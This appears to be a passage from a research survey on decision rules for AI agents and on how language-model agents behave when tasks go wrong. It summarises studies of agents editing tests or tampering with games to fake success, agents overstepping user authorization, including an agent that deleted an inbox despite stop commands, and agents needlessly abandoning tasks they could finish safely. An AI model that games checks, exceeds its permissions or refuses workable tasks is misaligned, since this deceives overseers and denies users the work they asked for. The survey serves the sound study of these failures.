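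Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows that what an agent should optimize can also depend on whether it acts for its user or for the designers and regulators responsible for many agents. A single user makes one choice at a time and may reasonably be risk-averse. For the designers, each choice is one of many, so maximizing the average outcome almost certainly gives a better total. The usual design of agents already implies this risk neutrality, which Thoma argues deserves more scrutiny.

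The migration illustrates the conflict. Suppose 1,000 agents each face such a night, the third environment has a probability of 3%, and the nights are independent. If all the agents use FORCE, their total payoff will be about 5,360, compared with 3,700 for RETRY, and FORCE has a more than 99% chance of producing the higher total. But the agents will also destroy about 30 databases, and the owners of those databases do not benefit from the other 970 results. The argument from large numbers also fails if all the disks come from one batch, so that either all are faulty or none is. The chance that every disk is faulty is then about 4% (0.03 / 0.7), and if they are, the agents destroy about 700 databases, one for each server that stays down.

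### The risks that AI models take

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured the attitudes to risk that current language models already have. One test offered a model a choice between a sure number of tokens, from 5 to 15, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. By varying the sure amount, they estimated the point at which the model switched from the gamble to the sure tokens. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, halfway between the last sure amount that is worse than the gamble and the first that is at least as good. They repeated the test with the model choosing for itself, for a human and for another AI system:

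| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Five of the nine models tested chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were most cautious, or tied for most cautious, when choosing for a human. The other four made the same choices for every recipient, so their choices show no sign of accounting for how a person might feel about the risk.

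Newer models were generally closer to neutral. The full-size OpenAI models moved from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models more often calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one, which would also explain why rewording the question affects them less. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with strong risk aversion in six of 13 realistic scenarios. The paper's figures show that its answers varied more with the wording than those of the three other models in that comparison, although the text describes it as the most stable of the four. When choosing between investments for a teachers' pension fund, Claude Opus 5 picked the safer one despite noting that the riskier one had a higher average return, because a shortfall would harm retirees who could not make up the loss.

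GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were both more risk-averse at higher stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral about gambles worth $10 on average, but when the average was $10 million, it would accept a sure amount about 8% lower. For Claude Sonnet 5, this discount grew from 10% to 24%. A designer who tested an agent only on small sums would therefore misjudge how it handles large ones.

These tests used only even-odds gambles, while the migration decision depends on a small chance of a large loss. Mikaelson and colleagues say that future work should cover such cases and that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

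### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Maximizing expected utility also causes problems when probabilities are very small. Suppose an agent is guaranteed a payoff of 10, and someone repeatedly offers to multiply the payoff by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. If the agent's utility equals the payoff, each exchange raises its expected utility almost tenfold, so it should accept every time. After 10,000 exchanges, it has about one chance in 22,000 of an enormous payoff and will almost certainly get nothing.

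In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas examine sequences like this and show that any theory of choice must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. A reckless theory, in their sense, requires giving up a sure good for a minute chance of something vastly better. A timid theory at some point requires passing up an enormous increase in the payoff because of a slight drop in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows every exchange in the sequence to be an improvement even though the last position is not better than the first.

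An upper limit on utility prevents the reckless result but leads to the timid one, because an agent close to the limit has almost nothing left to gain. Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, which can be dangerous if the unlikely outcome is a disaster. For example, an agent that ignores probabilities below 1% may work for the operator for whom losing the data has a utility of −8,000. If the third environment has a probability of 0.9%, the agent will force the migration, although FORCE has an expected utility of about −63.

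## Is aiming for good enough safer than aiming for the most?

An agent that maximizes expected utility will risk the data whenever its estimates make a forced migration look slightly better. An agent content with a modest result would have no use for the extra points. The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described people who choose in this way. They set an aspiration level, the lowest payoff they regard as satisfactory, examine options one after another, and take the first that reaches the level. A year later he called this "satisficing". (Good-enough synthesis, despite its name, is a form of dominance and sets no such level.)

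In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house considers $15,000 acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000, even though a later buyer might pay $25,000. An option with several possible outcomes is acceptable only if all of them are satisfactory.

The level that counts as good enough can also change, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. People may look for new options instead of lowering it. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice led to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds, they tried to invent alternatives that depended less on luck.

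In the migration example, RETRY and STOP qualify at a level of 1 and FORCE does not, so the agent uses whichever of the two it examines first. At a level of 2 only STOP qualifies, and above 2 nothing does. An agent that starts high and lowers its level until some strategy qualifies will therefore choose STOP, which gives up on the task. An agent that starts at 1 and raises its level as far as it can will do the same. Both end up with the strategy that has the best worst case, which is the maximin choice.

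### Saving effort, or a goal in itself

Simon proposed satisficing because people cannot carry out the calculations that maximizing requires. He estimated that from the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ possible variations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. When he looked only for a clearly winning line, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions. A player with unlimited computing power would not need this shortcut.

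Satisficing can even maximize the average result if the acceptable level is calculated correctly. A seller who knows the chances of future offers should set each day's minimum price equal to the average price they would get by waiting. Suppose a buyer will certainly pay $12,000 on the third day, and on each of the first two days offers of $10,000, $14,000 and $18,000 are equally likely. On the second day the seller should accept anything above $12,000, so waiting until then brings an average of $14,667. The seller should therefore refuse $14,000 on the first day. Simon points out that this calculation needs nearly complete information about future offers. A seller without it would start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

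Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, treat a good enough result as the proper goal whenever nobody can assign meaningful probabilities. More computing power would not help, because what is missing is information about the world. For someone who decides they need $1 million to retire, the investments with the highest expected return may not be the ones that would provide that sum under the widest range of conditions.

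### When a target makes the agent reckless

Suppose the agent receives a target payoff and maximizes its chance of reaching it. As before, the backup server returns with a probability of 30%, and the third environment, with no server and a faulty disk, has a probability of 3%:

| Target | RETRY | STOP | FORCE | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% | 97% | RETRY or STOP |
| At least 2 | 30% | 100% | 97% | STOP |
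| At least 8 | 30% | 0% | 97% | FORCE |
| At least 10 | 30% | 0% | 30% | RETRY or FORCE |

No target leads the agent to choose RETRY alone. A target of 8 gives the agent a yes-or-no goal again, so reporting promptly counts the same as losing the database, and FORCE dominates the other strategies.

This agent can be more reckless than one that maximizes expected utility. If the third environment had a probability of 60%, FORCE would still reach 8 more often than RETRY (40% of the time versus 30%). But FORCE's average payoff would be about −56, so a maximizer would reject it.

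Setting a level for the average payoff is no safer. At a 3% risk, RETRY averages 3.70 and FORCE averages 5.36. Both meet a level of 3, so the agent forces the migration if it examines FORCE first. A satisficer can be as reckless as a maximizer, depending on where the designer sets the level and what it applies to.

### Staying acceptable when the estimates are wrong

Schwartz and colleagues call their alternative robust satisficing. The decision-maker first decides what would be good enough, then picks the option that remains good enough under the widest range of conditions. Info-gap decision theory, the formal version, starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be:

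robustness(σ) = the largest error in the estimate at which σ is still certain to reach the required level

In one of their examples, a student is choosing between Brown and Swarthmore to study field biology. If Brown has three suitable biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown would still be satisfactory if one left, but Swarthmore might not be. The student can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

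For the migration, suppose the agent's best estimate for the third environment is 1%, but it has no idea how far off that is. The server's chance of returning stays at 30%. The table shows how high the probability of the third environment could be before each strategy's average payoff fell below the required level:

| Required average | RETRY | STOP | FORCE | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No limit | No limit | 6.1% | RETRY or STOP |
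| 3 | No limit | Never acceptable | 5.2% | RETRY |
| 5 | Never acceptable | Never acceptable | 3.3% | FORCE |

If the required average is 3, robust satisficing selects RETRY, while an agent that trusted its estimate and maximized would select FORCE. If the required average is 5, only FORCE qualifies, so the robust satisficing agent also selects it and risks the data.

Robust satisficing looks like a form of worst-case reasoning, since the agent checks, for each size of error, whether the worst case within that range is acceptable. Schwartz and colleagues reply that the minimax rule is only a "cousin" of robust satisficing, because people sometimes cannot say what the worst outcome would be, and because robust satisficing is meant to manage uncertainty rather than bad outcomes.

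The first part of the reply holds up. The agent doesn't need an outer limit on its errors, and the two rules can lead to different choices. At a required average of 5, for example, an agent that prepared for the worst possible disk risk would choose RETRY instead of FORCE. The second part is less reassuring. A single unacceptable case within the range disqualifies a strategy, but no matter how bad a case outside the range is, it has no effect on the choice.

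*Tough enough?* (2022) raises a different challenge while examining policy decisions in which nobody knows the probabilities. The rule may be plausible only because people tacitly think in probabilities. It is hard to see why a wider range of tolerable errors should matter unless the truth is more likely to fall inside it. The problem gets harder if the 30% estimate for the server may also be wrong. The agent must then decide how many points of error about the server count as much as one point about the disk, and it can hardly do that without some idea of which error is more likely.

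### Choosing among the things people already do

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of satisficer that chooses at random, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls a quantilizer. It needs a trusted distribution *D* over actions, such as how often people would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q* of the distribution, and draws an action at random from that part.

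An action that lies wholly within the best fraction has its trusted frequency divided by *q*. An action on the boundary gets less than that, and all lower-ranked actions get nothing. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q* for every action *a*

Now suppose each action does some amount of harm, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions gives:

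expected harm under *Q* ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under *D*

With *q* = 0.1, the agent does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the people whose actions it samples from, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose trusted operators would choose RETRY 60% of the time, STOP 39% and FORCE 1%. With a 3% risk for the third environment, FORCE ranks first and RETRY second. The best tenth of the distribution then consists of the 1% for FORCE and 9 of the 60 points for RETRY, so FORCE rises from 1% to 10%:

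| *q* | RETRY | STOP | FORCE | Chance of losing the data | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the operators) | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.03% | 3.05 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0% | 2% | 0.06% | 3.73 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.3% | 3.87 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3% | 5.36 |

Most of the sensible improvement comes at *q* = 0.5, where the agent no longer gives up. Lowering *q* to 0.1 adds little to the average and multiplies the risk by five. At 0.01, the quantilizer behaves exactly like a maximizer.

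The limit on how often the agent uses FORCE holds even if its beliefs or payoffs are wrong. But the limit is only as good as the trusted distribution. If one operator in ten would force the migration, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would always force it. A quantilizer also never takes an action that no operator would take, so it can't invent a safer plan.

Taylor proved that no rule with the same bound on every possible harm has a higher expected utility than quantilizing. If a rule multiplied some action's frequency by more than 1/*q*, a harm that came only from that action would break the bound. An agent therefore does best by giving each action, from the highest-ranked down, as much probability as this limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

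MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when the same kind of choice comes up repeatedly. Suppose data is lost only if the agent forces the migration of both the main database and its copy. Operators who decide on each migration separately would force both in 1 of 10,000 cases. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately with *q* = 0.1 would force both in 1 of 100 cases, making data loss 100 times as likely. Quantilizing the two choices together brings the increase back down to a factor of 10, but the agent then has to plan both in advance.

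Quantilizing can also lose benefits that the designer forgot to state. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides an agent's performance into a stated reward and a hidden part. Quantilizing offers the best guarantee if the hidden part has an upper limit. If the hidden part could be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the demonstrations offers any guarantee. In the migration, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 never reports immediately, although operators do so 39% of the time. If those reports are how the team learns about outages, the agent has removed a benefit that its payoffs didn't include.

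Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A car between two hills earned reward for being far to the right instead of finishing, and a hopping robot earned it for leaning forward instead of moving. A pinball player earned the game's score, which it could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The agents that maximized these rewards exploited them in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better at what Carey wanted. But copying people worked somewhat better than quantilizing in the car and pinball tasks. The hopping task was the only one where a quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat imitation. The results are therefore stronger evidence against maximizing a flawed reward than for quantilizing it.

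A simple approximation is to draw ten actions from the trusted distribution and take the best, which uses FORCE 9.6% of the time. If good actions are very rare, the agent needs a huge number of draws. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation. Developers already do something similar when they penalize a language model for moving away from a base model during training, as noted in a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*. But a large enough reward can outweigh that penalty, so the penalty does not cap each action at a fixed multiple of its original frequency.

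### Aiming for a range

Quantilizers still favour higher scores. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* calls for more research on agents that don't maximize any objective. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for one such design. The designer chooses several quantities to track and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. For example, a shopping agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

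At each step, the agent picks a candidate action freely. If that action would push the expected totals out of the acceptable set, the agent randomizes between it and other actions that pull the totals back, giving those others the smallest probability that suffices. It then works out what to aim for in the next situation and repeats the procedure. If the original aspiration is feasible and the agent's model of the environment is correct, the expected totals are guaranteed to be acceptable.

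Suppose the migration agent should average between 3 and 3.5 points, again with a 3% risk of the third environment. It could meet this aspiration equally well by choosing RETRY 88% of the time and STOP otherwise, or by choosing FORCE 44% of the time and STOP otherwise. Limiting the average therefore doesn't prevent recklessness.

Tracking the chance of success and the chance of data loss separately works better. The designer could require at least a 25% chance of a successful migration and at most a 0.1% chance of losing the data. The agent could then use FORCE at most one time in 30 and would have to use RETRY at least 73% of the time. These limits on FORCE and RETRY depend on the agent's estimates, so an agent that underestimated the disk risk would use FORCE more often than the designer intended.

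Because many actions can fulfil an aspiration, Dima and colleagues suggest using safety criteria to choose among them. The agent could prefer actions whose results have low variance, which is about 17 for RETRY and 344 for FORCE. It could also stay close to a default policy learned from people, or avoid situations in which a malfunction would let it make the future very unpredictable. They advise making the agent more likely to take actions that score well on these criteria, but not pushing any criterion to its extreme, since that would be another form of maximizing.

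The experiments measured computation and did not test whether agents that aim for good enough behave more safely than maximizers. In randomly generated environments, the number of search rounds needed to set up the algorithm grew roughly in proportion to the number of tracked quantities.

### A reward that runs out

Designers can also cap the reward, so that an agent that has collected all of it gains nothing by going further. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a cap prevents an agent from exploiting its own reward. In one simulated task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned reward for finishing and for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The needs grew over time, and their growth counted against the agent, so the total from relieving them could never exceed 0.75.

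Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. With this action, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. A better plan was available on every layout checked, where an agent could have earned at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and still finishing the task. The cap made neglecting the task a bad plan, but the agents never learned the better one, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Subtracting 0.1 points for each reset got agents to do the task again in every run of the setup where Metoyer tried it.

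### Would a satisficer build a maximizer?

A satisficer could also reach its target by handing the task to a maximizer. MIRI calls this an obvious objection, since maximizing can be a very effective way to get a good enough result. A migration agent that needs an average of 3 could start a program that maximizes expected utility. The program would average 5.36 by forcing the migration, and the agent's rule allows that. An agent that wants to be as certain as possible of reaching its target even has a reason to delegate, because it could always do more to remove whatever might interfere.

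Quantilizers partly limit the risk that an agent will start a dangerous optimizing program. If trusted people would start one in 1 of 10,000 cases, an agent with *q* = 0.1 would do so in at most 1 of 1,000. This protection is weaker if people run optimizing programs every day, for example to schedule deliveries, because a dangerous one may then look like an ordinary action.

Adding an upper limit to the aspiration helps only a little. An agent that should average between 3 and 3.5 would exceed the limit if it always delegated to the maximizer. But it could stay within the range by delegating on 44% of nights and reporting immediately on the others, and the maximizer would still risk the data on each night it was used.

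## What do AI agents do when a task cannot be done?

The criteria so far are rules that a designer could build into an agent. Developers of language-model agents instead train a model on many tasks, and someone then has to test whether it retries, reports or gambles when a task goes wrong. Tasks that no honest strategy can complete make the clearest tests, because an agent that appears to succeed must have cheated.

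### Coding tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds impossible tasks from two well-known collections of programming problems. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench contains real bugs from open-source projects. Every problem has a written description of what the code should do and tests that check the code automatically. ImpossibleBench alters the tests to contradict the description. The one-off version changes one expected answer, so a test might require 5 where the description implies 4. The conflicting version adds a second copy of a test with a different answer, so the tests also contradict each other.

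The agents could open and change the test files, but they were instructed not to change them, and to stop and point out any test that was wrong. An agent that passes every test has therefore broken its instructions, and the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also checked that each project's own correct fix failed the altered tests. This left 349 tasks in each version, alongside 103 from LiveCodeBench.

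Best-effort synthesis gives an agent no reason to stop when a task's description and tests conflict. If the goal is to satisfy both, the agent starts at a losing history, where success is impossible and the definition of best effort allows any move. If the goal is only to pass the tests, the agent can achieve it by cheating. An agent that stops and reports the conflict is following some other rule or values something besides success.

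Many agents cheated instead of stopping. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. On the conflicting tasks, the rate was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. More capable models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. Agents cheated much less on the short problems, where GPT-5's rate was only 2.9% on the one-off version.

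Two changes lowered the rates, in some cases dramatically:

| Change | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Above 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
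| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The looser instructions were to follow the description and leave the tests alone, with no guidance on what to do if the two conflicted. The strictest instructions were to stop in that case. This stricter wording reduced cheating without significantly changing how many of the original, solvable LiveCodeBench problems the models solved. Making the test files read-only also helped, mainly with models that cheated by editing them.

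The stop option let an agent end its run by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human intervention. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on GPT-5 and o3. The large drop for those two models is hard to explain if their goal was to pass the tests by any means. An agent with that goal would ignore the option, since asking for help also means not passing.

Part of the drop, though, may simply come from agents having fewer chances to cheat, since the option lets them leave as soon as they find the contradiction. Without it, the instructions told agents to stop, but the set-up kept them going by requiring a fixed number of turns and returning an error report after each failed submission. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

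In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) instructed models to beat a chess engine so powerful that the models could not expect to win. The researchers work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Their instruction mentioned only winning, though the models could always have played fairly and lost. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, often tampered with the game without any hint that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

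### What newer models do

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. In each one, the agent could fix a real bug, but no correct fix could pass all the tests. Zhang told the agents about the contradiction at the start. They could keep working, ask for clarification, escalate to a human, refuse or stop.

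In 202 valid runs, the agents edited the protected tests three times. All three edits followed a forged message saying that a human had authorized the change. No agent edited the tests in the 150 runs without that message, even after reading that another agent had done so and gone unpunished. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the edits, and Gemini made one, which it undid on the next turn.

The models ended their runs differently. When Zhang added no message about other agents or permissions, Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in all 13 runs under the study's own strict instructions, but in none of the seven runs under wording from ImpossibleBench that only instructs the model to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol escalated in two of 16 runs across both sets of instructions. An operator who needs to make other arrangements learns more from an escalation than from an agent that just stops.

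The three edits do not show that newer models have almost stopped cheating, because each combination of model and condition had only two to seven runs, and an agent told about the contradiction in advance doesn't have to discover it after several failed attempts. Zhang also counted only edits to protected tests, whereas ImpossibleBench counts every way of passing the tests. OpenAI's 2025 models often cheated without editing the test files.

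*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a far larger study, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment in advance. The tasks were LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench, usually with one faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

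When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence only described how the system would score the work, and the rule against cheating still applied.

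Other agents' behaviour had an even larger effect. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect:

- A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.
- When an AI reviewer judged the cheats and rejected nearly all of them, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated.
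- In another experiment, six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test were enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%, although no cheat was in view.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

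Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and the problems were short, a kind on which models had cheated less in 2025. Seeing the same accepted cheat made every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheat more. Being able to report a faulty task therefore doesn't ensure that every model will report it.

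### Shortcuts where an honest route exists

Agents also cheat on tasks they could do honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) tested seven agents on writing programs that predict a value from a table of data. The agents could see their score on a public test, and a hidden test later measured how well their programs predicted. Each task's data had a planted flaw that let agents raise the public score without predicting better. Two of the three tasks also contained a real pattern. The third contained only noise, so an honest program could do no better than chance.

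AI judges found that 57.1% of runs exploited the flaw. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks with a genuine pattern, but only 16.3% on the impossible task. That last figure may be too low, because the judges looked mainly at the program an agent finally submitted, and agents frequently consulted the forbidden answers along the way. The two judges also agreed least often on this task. Still, the other two rates show that agents exploit the flaw even when there is a genuine pattern to find.

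Unlike an agent with a yes-or-no goal, an agent told to get the lowest possible error can always look for a lower one, so these tasks have no natural end. The instructions also told agents to keep experimenting until a human interrupted them, and never to pause and ask whether to continue. In half of the runs, the instructions didn't specify whether a result had to hold up on new data, so some of the shortcuts arguably broke no stated rule while improving the score the agents had been asked to improve.

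That defence fails for the other half. There, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned against these flaws, but the average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement, dropping from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. In the runs that both judges counted as cheating, six of the seven agents recognized the shortcut at least 88% of the time.

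### Overstepping in ordinary work

In everyday use, an agent that does more than its user asked is a more common problem than an impossible task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases of this and develops them into 286 test tasks, from office work to healthcare. In one, a user lets an agent consult a programming forum about an error, and the agent posts a reply there under the user's name. Every task can be completed without overstepping, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

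Four models ran every task in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for the best combination of model, settings and harness to 26.6% for the worst. *SNARE* (2026) reports almost the same average, 19.51%, for coding agents given harmless requests. Both studies used situations likely to tempt an agent to overstep, so neither figure estimates how often agents overstep overall.

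Several of the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made bear on what these agents are trying to do:

- Completing the task made no difference. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed and in about a fifth of the others.
- More reasoning made no overall difference, with 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- Harm made little difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when it did direct damage and 20.8% of the time when it did not, a gap that could be due to chance.
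- Everyday pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings (17.6%).

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since a model that is careful in one way may be careful in others. However, the link remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the type of work.

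Some agents failed because they did not stop in time, like the player in Basset and colleagues' game who keeps asking for help. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 35-step limit in 22% of its runs, mostly without completing the task. In one run, the user asked it to find a sales or revenue target in its workspace. It searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

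In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing without approval, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but on the real one it began to "speedrun deleting your inbox", as Yue put it in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). It carried on despite repeated commands to stop, and Yue had to shut it down on the computer it was running on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

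### Giving up when a safe route exists

Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and code that people download to extend what an agent can do. They took 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and paired each with a harmless user request. A skill might, for example, send private data elsewhere while doing its advertised job. The researchers checked that each request could be fulfilled without the risky step, so the agent could follow the skill, abandon the request or find the safe way to finish.

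The table shows six of the 15 combinations of model and harness they tested. The remaining runs failed for technical reasons.

| Model and harness | Took the risky step | Warned the user and gave up | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 17.9% | 38.4% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 17.1% | 21.7% | 58.9% |
| GLM 5.1 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 6.1% | 71.9% |
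| GLM 5.1 in Codex | 18.6% | 1.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 19.4% | 0.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI | 52.9% | 0.0% | 41.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took the risky step about equally often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished only half as many tasks safely. It gave up more often, which made it very little safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished about as many tasks safely as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it took the risky step in most of the others instead of giving up.

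Some of the abandoned tasks were not mistakes, since Liu and colleagues consider it reasonable to give up if an action needs the user's confirmation, but their figures don't separate those cases. They also attribute much of the difference in how often agents gave up to the harness, because agents in Codex and Gemini CLI almost never did. The results for the two models they ran in both Codex and Claude Code are evidence against this. GLM 5.1 gave up somewhat more often in Claude Code, and DeepSeek V3.2 only slightly more often (1.9% in Claude Code versus 0.8% in Codex). Both gave up far less often than the Claude models, which Liu and colleagues tested only in Claude Code.

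A safety measure can also make agents too cautious. Liu and colleagues wrote a "guard" skill with advice on recognizing risky skills. When they loaded it before every task, Claude Haiku 4.5 took the risky step in 7.2% of runs, down from 20.5%, and the other three models tested also improved. But on 40 harmless skills, agents with the guard were needlessly defensive 22.5% of the time on average. When agents could decide whether to read the guard, that rate fell to 1.9%, though the guard also prevented far fewer risky steps.

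### Does training on success explain it?

One explanation for the cheating is how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, an honest report of failure earns the same 0 as a botched attempt. A goal like this favours FORCE in the migration example, and training on it would favour cheating for the same reason.

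A small constructed calculation shows how the incentive works. Suppose a cheat gets past the checker with probability *a*. Cheating then earns *a* on average and reporting earns 0, so cheating pays even if it rarely works. Now let an honest report earn *r*, and let a detected cheat cost *c*. Cheating pays only if:

*a* > (*r* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

With *r* = 0.3, a cheat has to succeed more than 30% of the time to be worthwhile if there is no penalty, and more than 65% of the time if the penalty is 1. But if an agent must choose between reporting at once and making an honest attempt, the reward for reporting will make it give up whenever its chance of success is below 30%. Giving the same reward for a report after a failed attempt removes this problem, as long as the attempt itself doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

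Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested part of the explanation on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained it on coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks and rose slightly on the SWE-bench tasks. Before this training, they had taught some copies of the model a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. These copies also learned to cheat on the coding tasks, even when the training continued to reward them for following the principles. However, they still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks.

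The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating leads it to cheat on tasks that cannot be done. It does not show what happens if training never rewards cheating but also gives no reward for an honest report. Testing that would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks and rewarding honest reports in only one of them. A result for one small model also does not show what companies reward when they train their largest models.

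The training explanation fits the effect of Vaid's acceptance sentence well: telling agents what the checker accepts makes the reward more salient, and far more of them cheated when told. Anthropic found something similar when it assessed incidents during cybersecurity exercises. Its models had taken harmful actions, but they never pursued any aim other than solving the exercise, and they had sometimes tried to stop. The explanation fits other results less well. Agents gave up on tasks they could finish, and a stop button changed what GPT-5 did, neither of which would happen if agents valued only success.

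### Forgotten rules and misread permission

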